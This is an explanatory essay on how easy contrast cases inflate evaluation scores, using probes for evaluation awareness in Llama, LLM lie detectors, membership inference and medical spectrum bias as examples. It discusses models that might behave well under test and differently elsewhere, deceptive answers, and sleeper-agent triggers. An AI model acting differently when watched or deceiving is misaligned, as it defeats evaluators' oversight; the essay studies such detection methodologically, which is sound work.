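# Easy contrast cases in evaluations and whether they overstate capabilities of concern

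## What contrast cases are and why they matter

In many evaluations of AI systems, as in many evaluations of medical tests, a researcher gathers some cases that have a property and some that lack it, then measures how well the system tells the two groups apart. The result depends on the cases as well as the system. If the groups look very different for reasons unrelated to the property, a system can sort them well without detecting anything about the property.

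Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and not used in earnest, offers a clear example. Researchers worry that a model that recognises tests could behave well in them and differently elsewhere, though whether it acts on that recognition is a separate question. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, looked for this ability in the usual way in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. The test prompts came from three benchmarks, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which contain exam questions (many of them multiple choice) and school maths problems. The everyday prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and a chatbot. A simple classifier used the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, to sort the prompts into the two groups.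 At one layer, it labelled 98.8% of the benchmark prompts as tests, and none of the ShareGPT prompts.

Llama may recognise when it is sitting an exam, but a classifier's near-perfect score at separating exam questions from chat messages doesn't establish this. Exam questions have a rigid layout, often with lettered answer options, and chat messages mostly don't, so a classifier that detected only the layout would score just as well. Devbunova thinks layout explains most of the result, based on an experiment that varied prompt format and purpose independently. Devbunova did not hold back a validation set for the near-perfect figure, because format shortcuts make it trivial to reach.

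### The terms and the arithmetic

Positive cases have the property in question (here, the benchmark prompts), and negative cases lack it. Contrast cases are the cases that the system must distinguish from the cases of interest. They are ShareGPT messages in this example, healthy volunteers in a study of a medical test, and honest answers in a study of a lie detector. The target capability is the ability that the evaluator wants to measure, and it is a capability of concern if an AI system having it would be a reason for caution. A surface cue is a feature, such as length, layout or source, that predicts the label in one dataset but is not what the evaluator wants to measure.

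The classifier in the Llama example is a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier trained on a model's activations. It multiplies the activations h by learned weights w and adds a constant b to get a score, s = w·h + b. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gets the weights more simply, by subtracting the average activations over deployment prompts from the average over testing prompts. The resulting direction reflects every average difference between the two groups, including differences in layout.

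Scores can also come from a model's answers rather than a probe. The benchmark *EvalDetectBench* (2026) appends closed questions to a transcript, asking a model whether the conversation came from an evaluation or from real use. The score is the share of "evaluation" answers.

Turning scores into decisions requires a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that score above it, and specificity is the share of negative cases that score below it. Suppose three test prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three chat prompts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector correctly classifies two of the three tests and two of the three chats, so sensitivity and specificity are both 2/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 brings sensitivity to 1, because the detector then flags the test at 0.4 as well. Raising it to 0.65 instead brings specificity to 1, because the chat at 0.6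 then falls below the threshold, but the detector still misses the test at 0.4.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold) removes the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs:

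| Test prompt's score | Chat scores below it | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 | 2 |

The positive scores higher than the negative in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Ranks give the same answer. When all six scores are ordered from lowest to highest, the positives hold ranks 3, 5 and 6, which add up to 14. Subtracting 6, the smallest possible sum of three ranks, leaves 8, and dividing by the nine pairs gives 8/9. Hanley and McNeil established the link between AUROC and this kind of rank statistic in 1982, as *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* recounts.

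An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank cases the wrong way round. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one probe reached 0.931 on one benchmark and fell below chance on another.

AUROC is calculated only from scores and labels. If eight of nine pairs are ranked correctly, the AUROC is 0.89, whether that is because the test prompts have lettered options or because the model has worked out that it is in a test.

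### One score, three claims

People can cite a near-perfect score as evidence that the data contain a surface cue, that the system uses that cue, or that the system has the target capability. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A researcher can determine whether a dataset contains a cue without running the model under study. If a rule that uses only layout sorts the prompts well, layout is a cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this a shortcut opportunity. For example, photographs of cows mostly show grass, so a system could identify cows by detecting grass.

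A model may not use a superficial cue even when one is available. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied agents that learned when to call a tool through reinforcement learning, with prompts containing superficial cues that correlated with needing the tool. The agents learned to follow the cues, but the effect largely disappeared once the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which studies control policies that receive language instructions and visual input, formally distinguishes the presence of a cue in the training data from a policy's reliance on it. Let T be the task in the instruction and Z an irrelevant visual cue. The training data contain a cue when the mutual information I(T;Z) is above zero, meaning that seeing Z helps one guess T. The trained policy relies on that cue if its actions follow Z and hardly change with T. One can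 test for reliance by giving the policy the instruction for task A with the cue that accompanied task B in training, and watching which task it attempts.

When researchers use a probe, either the probe or the language model might be using the cue. The probe is a classifier that the researchers trained, and it can pick up layout from the activations even if the language model never uses that information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, stress that high probe accuracy shows only that a property can be decoded from the activations. The property may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on the output, or the probe may be decoding something else that correlates with it. The 98.8% in the Llama example is therefore good evidence that the activations differ in some way between exam questions and chat,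 which is unsurprising, but it provides very little evidence about what Llama does with the difference.

People usually want to know whether a model has the target capability, and a score on easy contrast cases provides almost no evidence either way. A model with real evaluation awareness would presumably yield a near-perfect score on these prompts, but so would a model whose activations register only the prompts' layout.

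Exposing a cue therefore does not show that the capability is absent. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, which surprised researchers because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. (The story rests on a personal communication to one of the paper's authors.) In that case the score reflected little besides the cue. But an animal with good colour vision that also smelled the paint would have produced the same result in the first experiment. Devbunova does not claim that Llama lacks evaluation awareness. A failed probe would not show that it does either, since *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that information can be present in a form that a particular probe cannot read.

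A model's reliance on layout seems worth knowing about, because real benchmarks have recognisable layouts. If a model behaved differently whenever it saw four lettered options, its results on much of MMLU would be a poor guide to its everyday behaviour, whether or not it understood that it was being tested. Still, detecting a format is a narrower ability than recognising a test. A model that relied on format would fail to recognise a test written to look like ordinary chat, and evaluators would fall back on such tests if a model had learned to spot the usual format.

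### Two consequences of an inflated score

The effect of an inflated score depends on what people take it to measure. If they take it to measure a capability of concern in the model, the model will look more worrying than it is. Devbunova warns that governance mechanisms relying on probe accuracy could systematically overestimate what models know about their own situation.

Memorisation is another case. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data, and a successful attack suggests that the model has retained something of the text. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight published datasets for testing such attacks. On all eight, simple classifiers without access to the model outperformed the best attacks that used it. High scores on those datasets therefore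 cannot show that a model leaks its training data.

When an evaluation measures a detector, an inflated score makes a safeguard look better than it is. Lie detectors for language models are an example. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a committed flat-earther. The false answers all came with a role-play system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) and the true ones all came with the default prompt, so a probe could score perfectly using the system prompt alone. They noticed the problem in their own data and built a version without it, but they note that several earlier lie detectors were trained on data with the same flaw. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained on honest versus deceptive instructions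 still separate the two kinds of instructions when the replies assert nothing that could be a lie.

Medical tests can mislead in the same way. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that when researchers recruit patients and healthy controls separately, the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the healthiest of the healthy, which inflates sensitivity and specificity respectively. In medicine, this error is called spectrum bias.

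Some studies can lead to both mistakes. Das and colleagues say membership inference can be used to detect test questions in training data and to audit methods that claim to make a model "unlearn" a text. The attack is itself the safeguard in those uses, so an inflated score can lead some readers to overestimate how much the model leaks and others to overestimate how well the auditing tool works.

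The two errors call for different kinds of caution. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from animal psychology, Morgan's Canon, under which one should not credit a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result. The rule is plainly prudent for a lie detector, since doubting the detector is a minor inconvenience and trusting it wrongly could let lies through. It is less comfortable for a capability of concern, because the sceptical reading is also the reassuring one. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) address this worry in *Position*, where they call for stronger evidence about human-like failures in AI. They argue that behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring or further study, but that claims about what is going on inside the model require interventions and tests of rival explanations. That division seems right, and it means that one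 can call the Llama result weak evidence of evaluation awareness without concluding that there is nothing to worry about.

There is also a case for letting a detector use cues. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detected the triggered behaviour of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to act normally until it sees a particular trigger, with an AUROC above 0.99. They argue that a safety filter has to detect danger but need not explain it. This defence holds as long as the cue accompanies the danger. A lie detector that relies on system prompts would work when the prompt makes the lie obvious, but detectors are needed mainly for lies without such a cue.

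### Why contrast cases are so often easy

Most of these problems start with how researchers get their labels. Inspecting and labeling each case takes time, and often nobody knows the right label. It is much easier to label cases by source, so that everything from MMLU counts as a test, everything from ShareGPT counts as real use, and every answer under the flat-earther prompt counts as false. But then any feature typical of a source becomes a potential cue to the label.

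Medical researchers keep using separately recruited controls for much the same reason. Pavlou and colleagues note that such studies are still the typical first validation of deep-learning algorithms in radiology, because they are more convenient and allow for a reference standard, a trusted diagnosis to compare with the algorithm's output. Pooling images from several sources can also introduce cues other than signs of disease. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia based on how common it was at that hospital.

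Sometimes a better contrast group isn't available. The clean way to test membership inference is to split one dataset at random, train a model on one half and use the other half as the non-members. For large commercial models, Das and colleagues explain, outsiders often have no held-out data from the same distribution and may not know what the training set was, so they have to assemble the two groups afterwards. In WikiMIA, a widely used dataset, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023, so dates in the text are mostly enough to tell the two groups apart.

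Collecting more cases in the same way does not help, because the new cases share the patterns of the same sources. Removing a single cue may not help much either. In the Llama experiment, the benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters and the raw ShareGPT messages 113, so Devbunova selected ShareGPT messages to match the benchmarks' distribution of lengths before training the probe. The probe still separated the two sets almost perfectly.

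## Why one classifier gets different scores against different contrast cases

Matching the prompts on length probably changed Devbunova's score so little because exam questions and chat messages differ in many other ways. How much a score moves when the contrast cases change depends on what share of them change and how heavily the classifier relied on the features that changed.

### The mixture rule

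An AUROC is a share of pairs, so when the negatives come in several kinds, one can sort the pairs by the kind of negative they contain. Let π₁ be the share of negatives of the first kind and A₁ the AUROC against that kind alone, and so on for the other kinds. A randomly drawn negative is of the first kind with probability π₁, and a randomly drawn positive then outscores it with probability A₁. Adding up over the kinds gives the mixture rule:

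AUROC = π₁A₁ + π₂A₂ + …

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, prove it as part of a more general result.

Suppose a classifier has an AUROC of 0.99 against easy negatives and 0.55 against hard ones. If 80% of the negatives are easy, its overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.902. Most readers would call that a good classifier, though it does little better than chance against the hard negatives. With equal numbers of easy and hard negatives, its AUROC would be 0.77, and with only hard ones, 0.55.

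Even if the 80/20 split is known, the total gives only a range for the score against the hard cases. The easy cases can contribute at most 0.8 to the total of 0.902, so the hard ones must contribute at least 0.102, which puts the AUROC against them at 0.51 or more. It could be as high as 1 if the classifier scored about 0.88 against the easy cases. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) derives the general bounds. By its formula, if easy cases made up more than about 90% of the negatives, a total of 0.902 would be compatible with any score on the hard ones. An evaluator can avoid the problem by labelling each negative as easy or hard, or by measuring the total under two different known mixes and solving for the two scores.

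Cieślak and Łubiński also describe a misleading fall in a score. They studied a verifier, a system that checks another model's answers, on the GSM8K maths problems. An answer succeeded only if it was right and in the required format. One part of the verifier judged the format alone, and the researchers measured how well its scores separated successes from all failures. At first, only 16% of the failures were well formatted, and the AUROC was 0.919. After further training of the model that wrote the answers, 96% of its failures were well formatted, and the AUROC fell to 0.506. The format checker performed almost the same against badly formatted answers alone, with an AUROC of 0.997 before the training and 0.995 after it. The overall AUROC fell because the model had mostly stopped making the mistakes that the checker could catch.

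Positives can also differ in kind. The overall AUROC is then an average over every combination of a kind of positive and a kind of negative, including combinations that cross groups, so averaging the within-group scores doesn't give it. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on COMPAS records of criminal defendants to rank people who did not reoffend above people who committed a violent offence. Its AUROC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants. Those scores leave out cross-group pairs, where the model ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend above a white defendant who did only 60.4% of the time, compared with 81.3% when the races were swapped.

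In an extreme case, a detector can rank perfectly within every group and still do poorly overall. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) describes a detector that scores everything in each group higher than anything in the group before it. With three equal-sized groups, each half positive, a third of the positive–negative pairs come from within a group, and the detector ranks all of these correctly. It ranks only half of the cross-group pairs correctly, so its overall AUROC is 2/3.

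The mix can therefore change which of two detectors looks better. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 published methods for predicting when a language model's answer is wrong, using four question-answering tasks. In 239 of the 595 possible pairings, one method beat the other on every task separately. In 66 of those pairings, the winning method lost under some mix of the tasks. But only 13 of the 62 reversals the researchers found in one half of the data held up in the other half under all three ways of marking answers as correct.

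### A classifier with one real feature and one cue

The mixture rule takes the score against each kind of negative as given. A simple example shows why those scores differ so much for a single classifier. Suppose an evaluator reduces each prompt to two numbers. The first, x₁, reflects the target capability, such as a sign in a model's activations that it recognises a test. The second, x₂, reflects a surface cue such as layout. Within each group of prompts, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Test prompts average 0.5 higher than chat prompts on x₁ and 2 higher on x₂.

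Let d be the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. For a randomly drawn test prompt and chat prompt, the test prompt's value minus the chat prompt's is also normally distributed, with mean d and variance 2, because each value has a variance of 1. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A classifier that uses only x₁ therefore has an AUROC of Φ(0.5/√2), or about 0.64, and one that uses only the cue has an AUROC of Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92.

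The best possible classifier weights each feature by its gap, so its score is s = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂. The average of s is 0.5 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 = 4.25 higher for tests than for chats. Its standard deviation is √(0.5² + 2²), about 2.06, so d is 4.25/2.06, or about 2.06. The AUROC is about 0.93, only about 0.01 higher than with the cue alone. Using the cue therefore improves a learning algorithm's performance on such data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result for regression, that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data like the training data.

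The same classifier gets different scores when the chat prompts change. If the new prompts have the same average layout value as the tests, the cue no longer contributes to the gap in s, which falls from 4.25 to 0.25. The standard deviation stays at 2.06, because layout still varies from prompt to prompt and still has four times the weight of the target feature. As a result, d falls to 0.12 and the AUROC to about 0.53. If the new prompts instead look more like tests than the tests themselves do, by the same 2 units, the gap in s becomes 0.25 − 4 = −3.75 and the AUROC falls to about 0.10.

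| Classifier | Cue as in training | Cue matched | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best combination for the original data | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Cue only | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Target feature only | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A classifier retrained on the matched set would learn to ignore layout, which no longer helps, and would score 0.64 (bottom row). The original classifier's fall from 0.93 to 0.53 therefore shows that it relied on layout. The fall does not show that the prompts (or the activations) lack information about the target, because the retrained classifier uses that information on the same matched set. An evaluator who tests only an old probe on matched cases could easily conclude that a model lacks a capability that a new probe would detect.

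The classifier's score also depends on how the evaluator matches the two groups. In the example, the groups have the same distribution of layout values, but a given test and a given chat can still differ in layout, and those differences affect the classifier's output much more than the target feature does. If the evaluator compared only pairs with identical layout values, the layout cue would cancel within each pair, and the original classifier would get 0.64 without retraining.

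Experiments with images show the same pattern. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used handwritten digits drawn in various textures. Probes were trained to name the digit from fixed image features, mostly the outputs of neural networks that were not retrained. When each digit always had its own texture in training, the probes were right 98.7% of the time on new images that kept the pairing. They were right only 0.5% of the time on images where the texture belonged to a different digit, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Probes trained on the same features, but with textures that carried no information about the digit, got 58.9% on these conflicting images, so the features did contain usable information about shape. Probes trained with textures that matched the digit three times in four fell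 in between, at 38.3%.

A score well below 0.5 is a useful warning sign, because a classifier that consistently ranks cases backwards is probably detecting a real difference between the groups. If the evaluator deliberately reversed a cue, the obvious explanation is that the classifier relies on that cue, and some lie detectors fail in this way. A low score can also occur by chance in a small sample, or because another feature reversed along with the intended one, but an evaluator can check for both.

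A classifier can still rely on the cue without getting such a score. If the gaps in the example were swapped, to 2 for the target feature and 0.5 for the cue, the best classifier would still use the cue but would get 0.90 on the reversed set. Averaging can also hide a reversal. If half of the chat prompts keep the original cue and half have it reversed, the mixture rule gives the original classifier an AUROC of about 0.51, which looks like chance performance but is the average of 0.93 and 0.10. When there are more than two possible answers, the errors can show whether a classifier is following the cue. In a version of the experiment with photographs of objects, Park and colleagues found that probes trained on a perfect texture cue were right on 11.4% of conflicting images, about what guessing would give, but chose the texture's class 85.5% of the time.

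### Why a fully confounded set cannot settle the question

All of these tests need cases where either the cue or the target property is present without the other. A fully confounded set has no such cases, because every test prompt has an exam layout and no chat prompt does. A perfect detector of layout and a perfect detector of test recognition would agree on every prompt in the set, so they would have identical accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC.

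An imperfect score is no easier to interpret. A classifier that misreads the layout one time in ten gets 90%, and so does one that detects a real but unreliable capability. Any accuracy that the capability could produce could also come from misreading the cue at some rate. Testing on held-out data from the same dataset does not help, because that data has the same confound.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) formalise the argument in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They call a training set "diagonal" when several cues always vary together, for example when every object of one shape also has one colour and one size. A network can score perfectly on such a set by using only colour or only shape. But once colours and shapes appear in every combination, no network can classify perfectly by both colour and shape, because a red square would need one answer for its colour and another for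 its shape. Only these mismatched, or "off-diagonal", cases reveal which cue the network learned.

The same researchers trained three kinds of network on images in which colour and other features, such as shape and size, predicted the label equally well. All three relied overwhelmingly on colour. The researchers attribute this to simplicity, since simple rules are far more common among the network settings that fit the data. This gives some reason to suspect the simpler cue when a score doesn't show which cue a classifier used. In an evaluation that uses a probe, however, this reasoning applies mainly to the probe and not to the language model, since only the probe learned from the confounded set.

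Unlabelled cues are a further difficulty. When Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, the networks got perfect scores on the diagonal set, but age, gender and ethnicity together did not fully account for those scores, so the networks probably also used some other cue.

Most real datasets are only partly confounded, but a classifier that relies on the confound can still score well on them. Suppose 2% of the chat prompts have an exam layout. A classifier that relies on layout could rank all of them wrongly and still have an overall AUROC of 0.98, by the mixture rule. An evaluator can detect this by finding those prompts and scoring them separately. Evidence from outside the dataset can also help. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes that benchmark designers check that a capability score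 correlates with scores for related capabilities, as theory would predict, and does not also reflect unrelated ones.

### The dispute over which correlations are spurious

An evaluator has to decide which features are cues before separating a cue from the target. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose that every correlation between a single simple feature and the label in a language understanding task is spurious. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, makes any label more likely than another. For example, if the task is to judge whether a film review is positive, exactly half of the reviews containing "amazing" should be positive.

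Although "amazing" is a positive word, they argue that a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can follow a "not" or be sarcastic. The word's correlation with positive reviews reflects how often reviewers use it in each kind of review, and a system can exploit that correlation without understanding how words combine. They accept that this makes sense if the goal is just to sort reviews accurately, but they object to treating the resulting score as a measure of understanding.

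Real datasets fall well short of this standard, and Gardner and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose dataset builders start from balanced examples but discard each negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and draw another. The share of positive examples among those with the word is then 1/(2 − r), or two thirds when r is 0.5. This share doesn't depend on the dataset's size, so a larger dataset is just as biased, though the bias is easier to detect.

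They tested for such biases in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Very many words predicted the label, including ordinary ones like "for" and "to". They then gave a model trained on SNLI single words with no other text. On average, the model gave each label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words most strongly associated with it than for the words least associated with it. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural. The model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

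Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition groups very different correlations together. Suppose diners like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review in sentences like "the pizza was amazing". Other diners might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers using "amazing" as a criticism. Changing "pizza" to "movie" preserves the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein therefore distinguishes whether a feature is informative about the label from whether changing the feature would change the label. (Contrast sets apply the second idea to individual test examples.) The correlations most worth removing are those where the feature is informative but changing it would not change the label, as with "pizza".

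Eisenstein also shows that a word can be uninformative and still matter. For example, a dataset's positive reviews might split evenly between "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing", and its negative reviews between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". No single word would predict the label, so the data would meet Gardner and colleagues' standard, yet swapping "delicious" for "disappointing" would still reverse the meaning. The data would meet the standard only because the negations balance exactly, which Eisenstein expects to be extremely rare in real language. He concludes that a useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the particular task.

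Eisenstein seems right that the two kinds of correlation differ, and his distinction fits the idea of a surface cue better. Gardner and colleagues' criterion is more practical, because anyone can check it by counting, while Eisenstein's requires a judgement about causes. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that in language tasks the label really does depend on many of the features people call spurious, and that neither criterion handles these features well. Even a correlation that is spurious in the causal sense can be reliable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the tide can still be used to predict how bright the night will be.

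The causal test is hard to apply to evaluation awareness. Whether a prompt is an evaluation depends on why somebody sent it, and editing the text doesn't change that purpose, so the causal test, taken literally, would count every feature of the text as spurious. Eisenstein notes that when the label causes the text, one should instead ask whether changing the label would change the feature. Lettered options exist partly because they make evaluations easy to mark, so by this standard layout is to some extent a real effect of being an evaluation. An evaluator who removes every trace of it may be removing some of what makes an evaluation recognisable.

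### When matching removes part of the signal

Medical researchers call this error over-matching. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* describes how it arises in the search for substances in the body that indicate a disease. Researchers often choose healthy controls who share a characteristic with the patients, to rule out irrelevant differences. But if that characteristic is a mediator, a step in the process that leads to the disease, the controls will also resemble the patients in everything that goes with it, and a valid marker will look worse than it is. In *Screening for Preterm Birth*, the researchers had one control group matched to the patients on age and another matched on both age and body mass index. They searched for markers using only the first group, partly because nobody had established whether body mass index was a nuisance factor or a step on the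 way to preterm birth.

In the two-feature model, suppose that half of the 2-unit gap in layout exists because some prompts are tests, and the other half is an accident of where the prompts came from. An ideal evaluation would remove only the accidental half, leaving a gap of 1 in layout and 0.5 in the other feature, and the best classifier would score about 0.79. The unmatched set overstates this at 0.93, and matching completely on layout understates it at 0.64. Understating is the more dangerous error for a capability of concern.

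Matching on one feature can also remove a signal that lies entirely in another. Suppose the gaps are the original 0.5 and 2, but the target feature x₁ and the layout feature x₂ now have a correlation of 0.25 within each group. To find a test and a chat with the same layout value, an evaluator has to pick tests with unusually little exam layout or chats with unusually much. Because of the correlation, those tests tend to be low on the target feature and those chats high. Among pairs with equal layout values, the expected gap in the target feature is 0.5 − 0.25 × 2 = 0. A classifier retrained on such pairs would score 0.5, even though the target feature alone still gives 0.64 in the full data.

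Statistical adjustments carry a similar risk. In their comparison of 35 methods, Movahhedrad and colleagues found that all 66 reversals disappeared once they rescaled each method's scores to have the same distribution on every task. They warn that this can discard useful information, since a model may really be wrong more often on some tasks than on others. Filtering can also remove too much. Gardner and colleagues point out that "nobody" is so closely tied to one label in SNLI that removing the biased examples could remove almost every use of the word from the dataset.

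When nobody knows how much of a feature belongs to the signal, an evaluator can at least report scores with and without matching. In the example where half of the layout gap was real, the two scores, 0.93 and 0.64, fall on either side of the correct score, 0.79. With real data, the correct score may fall outside that range, because a set matched on one cue can still contain others that inflate the score, as Devbunova's length-matched prompts probably did.

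## Medical studies with different control groups

The gaps in the two-feature example were made up. Medicine has real data on how much scores change with the choice of controls, because many research groups have evaluated the same diagnostic tests on different kinds of patients.

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) first described the problem, in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*. They argued that a study needs a broad enough range of people both with and without the disease. Otherwise the test may look better than it is at both confirming the disease and ruling it out. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours release into the blood. In an early study, 35 of 36 people with advanced bowel cancer had raised levels and healthy people had much lower ones, which suggested a use in screening. But the study had left out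 early cancers, which a screening test has to find. The test did far worse in later studies that included early cancers and other bowel diseases. Their other example, the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, also seemed promising at first but proved disappointing.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) write in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that other researchers took the term "spectrum bias" from Ransohoff and Feinstein's discussion of the patient spectrum. Ransohoff and Feinstein did not use the term. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", because a test performs differently in different groups of people. That is fair, but "bias" is still a good word for the mistake of applying one group's figure to another.

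### How the range of patients changes a score

Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. Measurements always contain some error, so someone with a true level of 6.9 may well measure 7.1, but someone with a true level of 5.0 almost never will. Most of a test's mistakes involve people near the cut-off, so its accuracy depends on how many such people are in the study.

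Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a diagnostic test in two populations, each with 20% of people having the disease. In the first, true levels of what the test measured followed a single bell curve, with many people close to the cut-off. The test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, true levels formed two separate humps with few people between them, and sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%. Researchers can easily create a population like the second by recruiting patients from a hospital and controls from the community.

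The test measures glucose, as it should, rather than a surface cue, and it does so equally well in both populations. The higher figures are correct for people who are clearly sick or clearly well, and are misleading only for a doctor whose patients include many borderline cases.

Healthy controls can also inflate a score by letting a test rely on something like a surface cue. B-type natriuretic peptide, a substance in the blood, rises in heart failure, but Usher-Smith and colleagues note that it may also rise in kidney failure and in high blood pressure in the lungs. A study that compared heart-failure patients with healthy volunteers could not show whether the substance indicated heart failure or serious illness more generally. A lie detector tested only on blatant lies would have the problem of easy cases. The flat-earther prompts in the study by von Klinski and colleagues caused something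 like the surface-cue problem.

The difference can matter a good deal to an individual patient. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection in a practice where 10% of patients with the relevant symptoms have an infection. One report compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. On those figures, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of having the infection. Another report tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lowers the chance to 50%. A doctor who had read only the first report would probably prescribe too many antibiotics.

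### One source population or two

The standard way to avoid this is to enrol everyone who arrives with a suspected disease, before anyone knows who has it, and give each person both the test under study and the reference standard. Holtman, Berger and colleagues call this the classic design in *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*. Participants who turn out not to have the disease might still plausibly have had it, and they have whatever other conditions brought them to the doctor.

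In a two-gate design, researchers instead recruit people already known to have the disease and find people without it elsewhere. Pavlou and colleagues warn about this design, which Devbunova's comparison of benchmark prompts with ShareGPT messages also had.

A case-control study can draw both groups from one population, although people often use the term for two-gate studies. In a nested case-control study, researchers first enrol a cohort of people with a suspected disease and establish who has it. They then run the new test on the cases and a random sample of the others. Holtman and colleagues give the example of a cohort whose members gave blood when they enrolled. Researchers later analysed the blood of 100 members with pneumonia and 100 without, to compare devices that measure a marker of inflammation. This design saves a lot of testing, and the controls are no healthier than the people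 a doctor would need to distinguish from the cases.

### Comparisons across many tests

Two large studies tried to measure how much design matters. Both used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 has a diagnostic odds ratio of (0.80/0.20) × (0.80/0.20) = 16. A useless test has a ratio of 1. The relative diagnostic odds ratio (RDOR) is the diagnostic odds ratio in studies with some design feature divided by the ratio in studies of the same test without it. An RDOR above 1 means that studies with the feature report better performance.

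Lijmer and colleagues (1999) examined 184 studies that evaluated 218 tests. The diagnostic odds ratio was 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) in studies that compared a diseased group with a separate control group as in studies of a clinical population. This was the largest effect they reported. The next largest, a ratio of 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3), came from using different reference tests to confirm positive and negative results. Only 15 of the 218 evaluations met all eight of their quality criteria.

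Rutjes and colleagues (2006) then repeated the exercise on 31 meta-analyses containing 487 studies, none of them from the meta-analyses that Lijmer's group had used. Their regression had roughly this form:

log diagnostic odds ratio = α + βS + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + … + error

Here α is the overall accuracy of the test, S reflects how readily results counted as positive in a study, and each X records whether the study had a particular design feature. The RDOR for the first feature is e raised to the power γ₁. Giving each test its own α keeps differences in accuracy between tests separate from the effects of study design. The model also allows the effect of a feature to differ from one meta-analysis to another.

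The choice of people again had the biggest effect. Studies with severe cases and healthy controls had an RDOR of 4.9, but the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are compatible with a huge effect or with none. Only five of the 487 studies, in two meta-analyses, had this design. The overestimate was severe in the meta-analysis of a laboratory test for a type of bacterial infection, but much smaller in the meta-analysis of a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

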